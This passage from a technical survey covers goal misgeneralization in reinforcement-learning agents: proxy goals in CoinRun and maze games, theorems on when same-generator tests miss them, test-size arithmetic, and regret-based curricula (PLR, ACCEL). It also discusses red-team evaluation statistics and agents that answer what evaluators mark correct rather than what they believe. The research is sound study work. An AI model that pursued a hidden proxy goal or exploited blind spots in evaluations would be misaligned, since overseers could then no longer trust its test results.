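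On each test set, the network trained on examples from the same generator did best. Performance dropped less on other generators' test sets than BERT's did, since every network still beat a fixed ranking of functions by how common they were. Networks trained on sampled inputs lost more on the solver's examples than networks trained on the solver's examples lost on sampled inputs. Unlike SimpleLogic's samplers, these generators did not all cover the same inputs, so some of the loss may come from inputs that a network's training generator could not produce.

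The four networks performed almost identically when each was tested on problems from its own generator. A team comparing only those scores would have had no reason to prefer one generator, even though the one that forced varied examples produced the most robust network overall. Clymo and colleagues also cite an earlier system for spreadsheet-style tasks that reached 97% accuracy on synthetic problems and 38% on real ones.

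### Results with newer language models

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) reports a crossed test in which the models succeeded. Pan and colleagues trained small language models to decide whether a logical formula can be made true, using three samplers. The models gave over 99% correct answers for every combination of training and test sampler. They had learned from worked solutions that included every deduction and backtrack, whereas BERT had seen only the answers. Pan and colleagues also held the ratio of conditions to variables nearly constant, which removed a clue much like SimpleLogic's rule count, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered more. The written steps were less robust than the answers, with only 86% of solutions correct throughout in the worst combination. The models also failed on formulas with more variables than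 they had trained on.

GPT-5 solved all the SimpleLogic-style puzzles in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025), including puzzles of depth 11 and puzzles with random characters in place of adjectives. It was given no training examples from the generator, so this was not a same-generator score. Claude Opus 4.1 got 93% with ordinary words and 65% with random characters. A much smaller Qwen model, trained on 40,000 of the generator's puzzles, got 73% and 53% respectively. Roy and colleagues varied depth and vocabulary but did not train on one sampler's puzzles and test on another's, so their results do not show whether a recent model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles would still fail on Label-Priority ones.

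Other recent failures involve tests outside the training generator's range. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch to transform strings of letters. The models were perfect on familiar sequences of operations but almost always wrong on new combinations. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to find a function's inputs from its output. It scored about 90% on unseen functions of the familiar kind, but 6% on functions that changed the length of the string. On the familiar kind it usually worked backwards through the function, while on the harder tests it more often tried one possible answer after another until it ran out of space. Adding training problems with exactly one solution restored much of the lost accuracy, even though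 those problems resembled the tests less than the original training problems did.

Training on generated puzzles can also improve results on tests that other people wrote. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated multiple-choice logic problems in which each wrong option had a nearly complete proof with one broken premise, leaving few superficial clues. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised a model's average score on eight outside benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning by up to 10.66 percentage points, with larger gains from richer logics. Developers of language-model agents can likewise score an agent on both their own pipeline's tasks and outside benchmarks.

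### Statistical shortcuts and proxy goals

BERT's use of the rule count is a statistical shortcut, because the rule count correlates with the right answer but does not determine it. A proxy goal concerns what an agent is trying to achieve. The cup robot could have either problem. If its goal is to fetch the cup but it has learned to look on red tables, it may search the wrong table first, then fetch the cup once it sees it elsewhere. If its goal is to visit the red table, it will go past the cup without picking it up, both on the way there and on the way back.

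The two problems also cause different kinds of failure. When BERT's shortcuts stopped working, its accuracy fell towards chance. The CoinRun agent still ran and jumped skilfully after the coin had moved, but went to the wrong place. Even in training, the rule count was sometimes misleading, since 7% of the Rule-Priority puzzles with 80 rules were false, whereas going right never reduced the CoinRun agent's reward.

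A low score in a crossed table therefore calls for a closer look at what the learner did. If researchers suspect a shortcut, they can count how often the wrong answers are the ones the shortcut would produce. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such a test, in which the experimenters planted a clue in the training data and broke its link to the answer at test time. Models with written-out reasoning frequently gave the answer that the clue suggested. To test for a proxy goal, researchers need levels where pursuing it leads to different behavior than pursuing the intended goal. A second generator may lack such levels too. If both generators put the coin at the right-hand end, an agent that only goes right will score well in every cell of the table.

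## Mazes with rare counterexamples: how likely a test is to find one

CoinRun's generator never moved the coin, so no test drawn from it could reveal the proxy goal. Other generators occasionally produce levels that would reveal it. For example, a program might put the cup on a different table in one of every thousand apartments. The chance that a test from the same generator catches a proxy goal then depends on how rare those levels are and how many levels the test contains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treated this rarity as a variable, first in a theorem and then in three maze games.

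### Which levels are distinguishing

The definitions compare two goals on a single level ℓ. As with CoinRun, let R(π, ℓ) be the expected return of policy π under the intended goal and R′(π, ℓ) its expected return under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

argmax R′(π, ℓ) ⊆ argmax R(π, ℓ),

where argmax stands for the set of policies with the highest return. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal:

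R(π, ℓ) < max R(·, ℓ) − C, for some π that maximizes R′(·, ℓ).

The paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", because an agent that follows the proxy may still succeed on such a level. Suppose a mouse in a maze is meant to find cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. Once the mouse reaches the corner, it can gain nothing more under the proxy, so it may sit there until time runs out, or it may wander off and come across the cheese. Both policies are perfect under the proxy, but only the first fails at the intended task.

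If walls completely seal off the cheese, every policy earns zero, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is. When C is above zero, some levels belong to neither class, because following the proxy there loses some reward, but never more than C.

A proxy-distinguishing shift is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. The worrying case is α near 0 and β near 1. A same-generator test draws its levels from the training distribution, so its share of distinguishing levels is also α, whatever β is.

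### A proxy goal within the training tolerance

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this with a tolerance ε, and assume that training may return any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 then states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

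R(π, training) ≥ max R(·, training) − ε and

R(π, deployment) < max R(·, deployment) − βC.

If distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, an agent can pursue the proxy on every level, appear well trained, and do badly once those levels become common.

The proof constructs such a policy. It acts optimally for the proxy on every level, and on distinguishing levels it picks a proxy-optimal behaviour that falls more than C short.

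1. On non-distinguishing levels the policy loses nothing, because whatever is best for the proxy there is also best for the intended goal.
2. On a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, since returns lie between 0 and 1. These levels make up a share α of training, so the average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε.
3. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so the average loss there is more than βC.

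For example, if α is 1%, ε is 2%, β is 90% and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is well within the tolerance, but more than 0.45 in deployment.

The same arithmetic gives a partial converse, which the paper does not state. A policy that falls more than C short on every distinguishing level loses more than αC on average in training. If αC is at least ε, training that stays within its tolerance of ε cannot return that policy. Training could still return a policy that follows the proxy on only some of the distinguishing levels.

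### How many test levels it takes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not calculate how large a same-generator test would have to be. The figures below come from applying elementary probability to their α. If the test levels are independent draws, each one is non-distinguishing with probability 1 − α, so the chance that *n* levels include no distinguishing level at all is

(1 − α)^*n*.

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, which requires

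*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α) ≈ 3/α.

| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | Chance that 300 test levels include none | Levels needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 29,956 |
| 0 | 100% | no number is enough |

When levels are quick to generate and play, a test of 3,000 is modest. Cobbe and colleagues used 10,000 test levels for CoinRun. If each test episode requires an hour of computer use or a human judge, even 300 may be too many.

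The table understates how many levels a test needs to reveal a failure, because it counts distinguishing levels, and an agent may fail on only some of them. If it fails on a share *f* of them, the number needed rises to about 3/(α*f*). The CoinRun agent that collected 59% of moved coins in passing missed 41% of them, so with a moved coin in 1% of levels, a test would need about 730 levels to have a 95% chance of including one miss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found partial failure in the mazes when they tested trained mice with the cheese in 122 different positions in a single maze. Mice trained with a higher α reached the cheese in more of the positions, but some still missed it in a few.

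Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models, and gets the same 299 trials for a rate of 1%. Kaur also calculates how strongly a run without failures favors a model that fails half as often over one that fails at a given rate. If the higher rate is 1%, 520 trials without a failure shift the odds toward the better model by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

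These calculations assume that the trials are roughly independent, but generated levels may not be. Suppose a language model generates 3,000 apartments by adding detail to 30 floor plans, and each plan fixes where the cup goes. A test of whether the cup ever leaves the red table then has 30 independent trials, not 3,000.

In an older experiment at DeepMind, random testing had already needed many episodes to find a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall required more than 300,000 random test episodes, more than the agent had needed for its training. The team then used falls by earlier, weaker versions of the agent to predict which starting poses were risky, and tested those first. For the median agent,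 this found a fall after 33 episodes on average.

A search like this could greatly reduce the number of levels needed to expose a proxy goal, if earlier versions of the agent had failed in a related way. But Uesato and colleagues chose only among starting poses that the training distribution could produce. If α is zero, neither a better search of the same generator nor a larger random sample would find a counterexample.

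### Averages and individual failures

Drawing a distinguishing level does not help much if the team looks only at the average score. By the second step of the proof, an agent that fails every distinguishing level loses at most α on average, and ordinary mistakes can hide that loss, as with CoinRun's moved coins.

Suppose an agent solves 95% of levels when its goal makes no difference, and the team knows this figure exactly. For a drop of α to equal twice the standard error of the test score, the test needs about 4 × 0.95 × 0.05/α² levels, which is 1,900 when α is 1% and 190,000 when α is 0.1%. The number of levels needed to see the drop in the average score thus grows with 1/α², faster than the number needed to draw at least one distinguishing level, which grows with 1/α. In practice the team would not know the 95% figure, because any earlier test of the same agent would already include the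 loss from the proxy.

Looking at individual failures is more efficient, but someone has to recognize the important ones. In the test of 1,900 levels, the agent would fail about 94 times for ordinary reasons and 19 times because of the proxy. A table of passes and fails records all of these as zeros. But a recording of a mouse sitting in an empty corner while the cheese lies elsewhere looks quite different from one of a mouse lost in a dead end, so watching even a sample of the failures could be enough to make someone suspect the proxy.

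*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this idea for failures that nobody anticipated. Its method keeps a running upper bound on the probability that the next trial will show a new kind of failure. A developer can check the bound after every trial and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the statistical guarantee. The method needs a way to decide whether a trial failed and another to decide whether the failure is of a new kind. For example, if the tester classifies a mouse that ends up in the corner as "got lost", the method will not count that failure as new.

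The basic guarantee also applies only to the distribution the trials came from. The paper extends the method to tests whose tasks have a different distribution from those in deployment, but a developer who samples from the training generator gets a bound only on surprises in environments from that generator. For CoinRun, this bound could be very low even if the agent ignored the coin whenever it was moved.

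### Three maze games

To see when agents learn the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13-by-13 grid, adapting ideas from earlier experiments by Langosco and colleagues. Each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, except those that must stay free. The mouse sees the whole maze and can move up, down, left or right. An episode lasts at most 128 steps.

In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The non-distinguishing generator always puts the cheese in the top-left corner, and the distinguishing generator puts it on any free square. The proxy goal is to go to the top-left corner.

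Cheese on a Dish adds a dish, which gives no reward. One generator makes non-distinguishing levels, where the cheese and the dish are on the same square, and the other places them independently. The proxy goal is to reach the dish. Reaching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish loses its chance at the cheese. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids, and the team deliberately made the dish easier to notice by marking its position on six of them and the cheese's on only one.

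In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is usually sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake will make long detours for keys it cannot use, and reach the chests late or not at all. The classification is only approximate here, since the reward lost to a detour depends on the layout.

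The other two games also have small impurities. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse cannot reach the cheese in about 7% of the mazes from the distinguishing generator, so those levels provide no evidence about its goal. A nominal α of 1% is therefore closer to 0.93%, which raises the number of levels from the 299 in the table to about 320.

### Training on a fixed mixture

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on a mixture of the two generators, with a share α of levels from the distinguishing generator and the rest from the other. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and added runs at 0% and 100% for comparison. The standard method, domain randomization, draws fresh levels from this fixed mixture throughout training. They trained for 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests, then measured the average return on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

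In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, the agents kept pursuing the proxy until α reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Domain randomization had looked safer in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced failures, but nobody had tried smaller positive shares there.

Low scores on the distinguishing levels could also have come from a lack of skill, so the team ran two further checks, which showed that the mice could still navigate the mazes but were pursuing the wrong things. First, the agents did well on non-distinguishing levels, apart from Keys and Chests agents that had trained at α = 100% and never seen such levels. Second, on distinguishing levels, return under the proxy goal was high where return under the intended goal was low. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy return is hard to define, the team instead counted the keys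 the mouse was carrying.

All 256 evaluation levels came from the distinguishing generator, which made the evaluation far more sensitive than a same-generator test would have been. At α = 1%, a test of 256 levels from the training mixture would include two or three from the distinguishing generator on average, with about an 8% chance of including none. At α = 0.1%, the chance of including none would be 77%.

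Detecting the proxy goal can nevertheless be much easier than training it away. In each round of training, the agent played 128 steps in each of 256 parallel mazes. If every maze was new, 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million levels, and when α was 1%, about 16,000 of them came from the distinguishing generator. In Cheese in the Corner, that was too few to teach the mouse to go for the cheese. Yet a test of about 300 levels from the same mixture would probably have included at least one that could reveal the proxy goal. One plausible reason for the difference is that a mouse already heading for the corner seldom finds cheese elsewhere, so it seldom gets the reward that would correct it, whereas a tester needs to notice only one failure.

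More training helps to a degree. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower values of α, the agents still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the paper's adaptive methods, which seek out levels with high regret.

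### Thresholds that depend on the game

The thresholds of 1% and 10% are specific to these games. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in one grid instead of six, domain randomization became fairly robust even at small α. The mazes, rewards and share of distinguishing levels had not changed, but the proxy was no longer easier to see than the cheese. A team could therefore know α exactly and still not know whether its agent was likely to learn the proxy.

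Theorem 1 does not settle this either. It shows that training might return a policy that pursues the proxy, but training might also return one that pursues the intended goal. The theorem is designed to leave out inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others. A team also cannot determine ε directly from a training run.

Brown and Young address likelihood more directly. Their model of how training shifts preferences uses 57 adjustable numbers to describe 298 agents. It might help a team rank the proxies it has thought of, but the evidence for it comes from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent.

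The experimenters also built the proxies into the mazes. They knew what the wrong goal was, wrote a separate generator of levels that would expose it, and set α themselves. With an ordinary generator, they can't set α directly. It has a different value for every proxy goal an agent might learn, and that value is unknown for proxies nobody has thought of. If an agent completes a large test of *n* levels with no visible failures, we can be 95% confident that it visibly fails on at most roughly 3/*n* of that generator's levels. But this limit is the same for a harmless agent and for one whose proxy the generator almost never exposes.

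A test designed to expose a suspected proxy needs far fewer trials than a random one. Kaur gives the example of a test that provokes a failure 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. One trial of this test without a failure provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean trials of an ordinary benchmark that an unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%. A maze with the cheese moved out of the corner is this kind of test, and nearly all of the 256 evaluation levels were such mazes.

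All of this depends on correct scoring, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume even on the rare levels. If the success check counts half of the agent's failures as successes, the number of test levels needed doubles, and if it counts all of them as successes, the effect is the same as setting α to zero.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result for agents that answer questions. They compare an honest agent, which reports what it believes, with one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as correct. The two agree on every question the evaluators can check, but may differ on something the evaluators cannot observe, such as whether the sun was shining at a weather station that did not record sunshine. No training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest agent, even if all the feedback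 is correct. Like Theorem 1, this result shows that the unwanted agent is possible, but not how often training would produce it.

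## Regret-seeking generators: test failures that become training levels

A fixed generator produces distinguishing levels at the same rate α however badly the agent does on them. An adaptive generator can make them more common. It tests the agent on many levels, keeps those where the agent falls furthest short of the best return, trains the agent on them, and then searches again with the improved agent. Researchers call this unsupervised environment design and usually describe it as a game between a student (the agent) and an adversary (the program that picks the levels).

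### Why the search uses regret

The adversary could pick levels where the agent's return is lowest, but this favours unsolvable levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner maze. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored had the cheese walled off, compared with about 18% of those from the generator that puts the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly everywhere, even with the cheese in the corner.

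Regret avoids this problem, because the best possible return on an unsolvable level is also zero. It also helps find proxy goals, because a mouse that always goes to the top-left corner has high regret only when the cheese is somewhere else within reach. An adversary that maximizes regret should therefore place the cheese away from the corner, even if nobody suspects that the mouse has learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. The experimenters who moved the coin in CoinRun had to suspect a proxy goal before testing for it.

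### Replaying levels and editing them

In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced a method that chooses among levels without needing to control how the generator makes them. Before each episode, the program either draws a new level or replays an old one. It replays old level *i* with probability

P(*i*) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(*i*) + ρ · P_stale(*i*).

The first term favours levels with high scores. The second favours levels the agent has not played for a long time, since their scores were calculated for an earlier version of the agent. The original score measured the error in the agent's predictions of its return, on the theory that an agent has more to learn from levels where this error is large.

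Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) replaced this score with estimates of regret in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. They also stopped training the agent on newly drawn levels. Their version of prioritized level replay (PLR) alternates at random between two kinds of round:

1. In a search round, the agent plays a batch of new levels without learning from them. The program estimates its regret on each and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size.
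2. In a training round, the agent plays levels from the store and learns from them, and the program updates their scores.

Leaving random levels out of training can help, even though it means less data, because they can pull the agent away from the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound for training in which a share *p* uses the regret-maximizing levels and the rest uses random ones. Once neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(1 − *p*) of the optimum, for returns between 0 and 1. The bound is zero when no training uses random levels, but it rises to 1 when half does, and then it guarantees nothing.

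PLR can only choose among levels that the generator draws. ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), also edits levels. After each training round, it makes small random changes to the levels the agent has just played, such as adding or removing a wall. The agent then plays the edited levels without learning from them, and ACCEL stores only those with high estimated regret. In the paper's mazes, this process started with empty rooms and built up complicated layouts over many rounds.

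ACCEL assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little, so the neighbours of a hard level are often hard too. This may be reasonable for edits to walls. But a single edit that moves the cheese out of the corner can raise a corner-seeking mouse's regret from 0 to nearly 1, and the mouse's regret before the edit would not guide the search towards that change.

### What an ideal adversary would guarantee

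These methods approximate an objective called minimax expected regret. Let G(π, Λ) be the average regret of policy π on levels drawn from a distribution Λ. The objective is to find the policy that achieves

min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ),

where the adversary may choose any distribution over the entire set of levels. Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that every policy π within ε of this minimum satisfies

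R(π, deployment) ≥ max R(·, deployment) − ε,

whatever distribution of levels it meets in deployment. The proof is short:

1. The agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal on every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any distribution the adversary could choose.
3. The deployment distribution is one of those, so the policy's regret there is at most ε.

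The bound in Theorem 2 does not depend on the share α. In the earlier example for Theorem 1, with α at 1% and ε at 2%, ordinary training could return a policy that lost more than 0.45 in deployment. Under Theorem 2, the loss with the same ε is at most 0.02. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimax. Other training methods may also find a policy that close to the minimax.

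The guarantee depends on an adversary that can reach every level. If the adversary only finds distributions whose regret is within η of the worst, the bound weakens from ε to ε + η, and η can be large. For example, if the generator always puts the cheese in the corner and the adversary can choose only among the generator's levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret on every level the adversary can find and nearly 1 on levels the adversary cannot find. This makes η close to 1, so the bound is uninformative.

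The theorem also needs adjusting when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose a cup is behind one of two identical doors. Any robot will sometimes open the wrong door first and lose a little discounted reward, so some regret is unavoidable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the bound for such cases. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem. Once the agent's regret is within the guaranteed bound on all levels, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't be reduced further, so the agent may stop improving on levels where it still could.

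### Making rare levels common

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with PLR and ACCEL in the three maze games from the previous section and compared them with agents trained on the fixed mixture. All methods drew new levels from the same mixtures and learned from the same number of steps, although PLR and ACCEL needed extra play to score levels.

Each search measured regret in one of two ways. The exact measure used the best possible return for every maze, found by computing shortest paths in the cheese games and by checking 21,600 possible collection orders in Keys and Chests. The estimated measure instead used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on that level. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change the walls and the mouse's starting point but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

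In all three games, PLR and ACCEL selected distinguishing levels more often than the fixed mixture did, except when they used estimated regret in Keys and Chests. In most cases the increase was enough to teach the intended goal. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of PLR and ACCEL was robust at α = 1%, whereas the fixed mixture was robust only from about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%.

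The paper's training settings imply that very few distinguishing levels were needed. In a run of Cheese in the Corner, ACCEL drew roughly 1.6 million new mazes, of which only about 16 would have come from the distinguishing generator at α = 0.001%. ACCEL could multiply these by editing the walls and starting point while leaving the cheese in place. PLR drew about twice as many new mazes but could only replay the distinguishing ones it found, and with estimated regret it was the least robust of the four combinations overall.

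Making the proxy more noticeable by marking the dish on more grids had weakened the fixed mixture, but it made little difference to PLR and ACCEL. In another experiment, the distinguishing generator placed the cheese only in a square region around the corner. The fixed mixture gave poor results whatever the size of the square, but some of the regret-based methods produced mice that could find cheese anywhere in the maze. Some mice trained with PLR or ACCEL still had blind spots where they failed to reach the cheese.

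### Levels the search never reaches

PLR can only replay levels it has already drawn, so it finds no distinguishing levels at α = 0 and may find too few when α is very small. Each combination other than ACCEL with exact regret therefore had a threshold value of α below which agents pursued the proxy in at least some of the games.

The same difficulty can arise without any proxy goal. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. The few mazes where the door blocks the only route require a different skill. Mead and colleagues found that replay methods fail as these environments grow, because random generation produces too few useful levels. They instead train a generator that builds each part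 of the level as the agent comes to see it.

Whether ACCEL can do better at α = 0 depends on its edits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four versions, each applying twelve small edits to a level. In the corner maze they worked as follows:

| Version | What happens to the cheese | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | It stays where it is | The version in the main experiments; cannot help at α = 0 |
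| Constant | The last edit puts it in a random place with probability α, otherwise in the corner | Less robust than identity |
| Binomial | About 35% of edited levels leave it alone; the rest treat it as in the constant version | Between the other two |
| Unrestricted | The last edit always puts it in a random place | Prevents misgeneralization even at α = 0 |

The constant version did worse than the identity version because it usually moved the cheese back to the corner, which destroyed the rare levels the search had found. The unrestricted version succeeded in all three games, with both exact and estimated regret. It could succeed at α = 0 because the edits are part of the process that produces levels, so the combined generator could produce distinguishing levels even though the original one could not.

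A designer also had to let edits move the cheese. This is easier than guessing the proxy goal, since a designer might let edits move every object by default. But in CoinRun, an editor that could only change platforms, pits and monsters would always have left the coin at the right-hand end.

### Why the best return seen so far is biased

In Keys and Chests, agents trained by ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than those trained on the fixed mixture. The estimate for a level is

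highest return ever achieved there − recent average return,

while true regret has the best possible return as its first term. In these mazes the highest return achieved can never exceed the best possible one, so replacing one with the other can only make regret look smaller. The error is largest on levels where the agent has never done well.

The following invented figures show how this can mislead the search. They suppose an agent that collects far more keys than it needs:

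| Level | Best possible return | Highest achieved | Recent average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

True regret is higher on the first level, which could correct the agent's goal, but estimated regret is higher on the second. An agent that consistently follows its proxy rarely gets a high return by chance, so its own record contains little evidence that a higher return was possible.

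The bias matters less in the cheese games, because a mouse that wanders into the cheese even once shows that a return close to 1 is possible. That return stays on record, so the estimate stays high for as long as the mouse usually fails. In Keys and Chests, a high return requires opening several chests quickly, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues note is unlikely to happen by chance when there are only three. They suggest that ACCEL did even worse than PLR here because its greater flexibility let the biased estimates mislead it more.

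Estimated regret has problems beyond proxy goals. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two common estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent always failed to levels it always solved. One estimate used the highest return achieved. The other, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent did better than it had predicted. Both estimates tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so much of the training went to levels the agent had already mastered. Training worked well with a close substitute for true regret, restricted to solvable levels, so the weakness was in the estimates rather than in the idea of training on high-regret levels.

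As an alternative, Rutherford and colleagues select levels by "learnability", *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. Learnability is highest at *p* = 0.5 and zero for levels the agent always or never solves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also selects levels this way, and *DiscoGen* (2026), a suite of tasks about discovering machine-learning algorithms, bases its environment-design task on Rutherford and colleagues' method.

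Learnability could also miss a proxy goal, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that nobody has studied it for this purpose. If a mouse always sits in the corner, its success rate on a maze with the cheese elsewhere is 0, so the maze gets the same score as an unsolvable one. If the mouse reaches the cheese by accident one time in ten, the score rises to 0.09, and the search can distinguish the maze from an unsolvable one.

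Mead and colleagues propose a different estimate based on the agent's own predictions during an episode. If the agent predicts a total return of 0.8 and a few steps later predicts only 0.3, it has probably made a mistake that lowered its return by about 0.5. This estimate can identify a hard level without comparing against a fully successful attempt, and in their experiments it outperformed the existing estimates. But they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, because the predictions may be too high on unsolvable levels. A maze where the mouse has never reached the cheese would again score zero.

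The agent's predictions can also rely on the same proxy as its behavior. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates barely changed when a coin came into view, so they would probably not fall when the agent ran past one. Comparing the agent with a second agent, as the earlier method PAIRED does, may not help either. If both agents go to the corner, they get the same return and the estimated regret is zero.

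### Repairing the agent and using up the test

In PLR, an agent's first attempt at a new level is a small same-generator test, because the agent has not trained on that level and does not learn from the attempt. If the estimated regret is high, the level enters the store and the agent trains on it, so a failure that could have revealed a proxy goal to a tester is used to correct that goal.

Turning test failures into training levels makes sense if the aim is a better agent, and the maze results show that it can work. But the stored levels are no longer a fair test, because the agent may have learned their particular layouts. Fresh levels from the generator still measure how well the agent does on that generator, and the average score on each new random batch, taken before the program selects any levels, tracks this performance over time. Edited levels cannot be used this way, because they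 are derived from levels the program selected for difficulty.

Training also makes the search less useful as a test. Before training, a search that finds no high-regret levels is some evidence that the agent has the intended goal. After many rounds of training against the same search, that result is expected whether training has corrected the agent's proxy goal or left only failures that the search cannot reach or its score cannot detect. In Keys and Chests, an agent could have low estimated regret while still collecting far too many keys. The evaluation showed this failure because it used distinguishing levels that the search had not selected.

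A team could preserve a test by keeping some feature of the levels out of training. Parker-Holder and colleagues did something like this in one version of an experiment with a simulated two-legged walker, whose training levels could contain stumps, pits and rough ground but never stairs. After training with ACCEL, the walker succeeded in 44% of episodes on stumps, 61% on pits and 73% on rough ground, but only 12% on stairs. Stairs may be harder, so the drop does not measure overfitting exactly, but a test limited to the trained obstacles would not have revealed the weakness.

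### Hand-designed mazes and worst-case samples

In the first paper on prioritized level replay, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel trained agents on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and tested them on 100 unseen levels from the same game's generator. Later papers tested agents on levels designed by people. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used mazes and, for a driving game, tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

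Parker-Holder and colleagues also used human-designed mazes, and added a program that generates mazes of 51 by 51 squares, with episodes more than ten times as long as those in training. Agents trained with ACCEL solved 53% of the generated mazes, compared with 25% for PLR, while the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. This is good evidence of a general navigation skill but weaker evidence about the agents' goals, since following a wall until the goal appears would work for many different goals.

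Rutherford and colleagues object that hand-designed test levels are arbitrary, and that they do not test the main claim for regret-based training, which is that agents will cope with the worst solvable levels. Their alternative works in four steps:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels and keep only solvable ones, drawing more until there are enough.
2. Let the agent play each level ten times.
3. Pick out the levels where it did worst, for example the bottom 1%.
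4. Let it play those levels again, and report its success rate on the new attempts.

The last step is needed because some levels will look bad only because the agent was unlucky in its first ten attempts. On the navigation task, all the methods had similar average success rates over the full sample but differed considerably on their worst levels. On a standard set of small mazes, most methods also scored about the same on the hand-designed test, but training by learnability did clearly better on the worst-case test.

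This protocol exposes rare failures better than an average does. If distinguishing levels make up 0.1% of the generator's output, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten, and if an agent always fails them, all ten will be among its worst levels. But if the generator never moves the cheese, the worst levels will be the mazes with the most awkward walls. Even when the sample includes distinguishing levels, a low success rate on them looks like a lack of skill unless someone also scores the agent under the proxy goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did.

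## EnvGen: test scores that steer the next training environments

Regret-based methods turn the levels an agent failed on into training levels. EnvGen, which a team at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill published in 2024, gives its generator, the language model GPT-4, only the agent's success rate on each task in a game. GPT-4 then sets up new training environments for the skills the agent lacks.

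### Four cycles of training and testing

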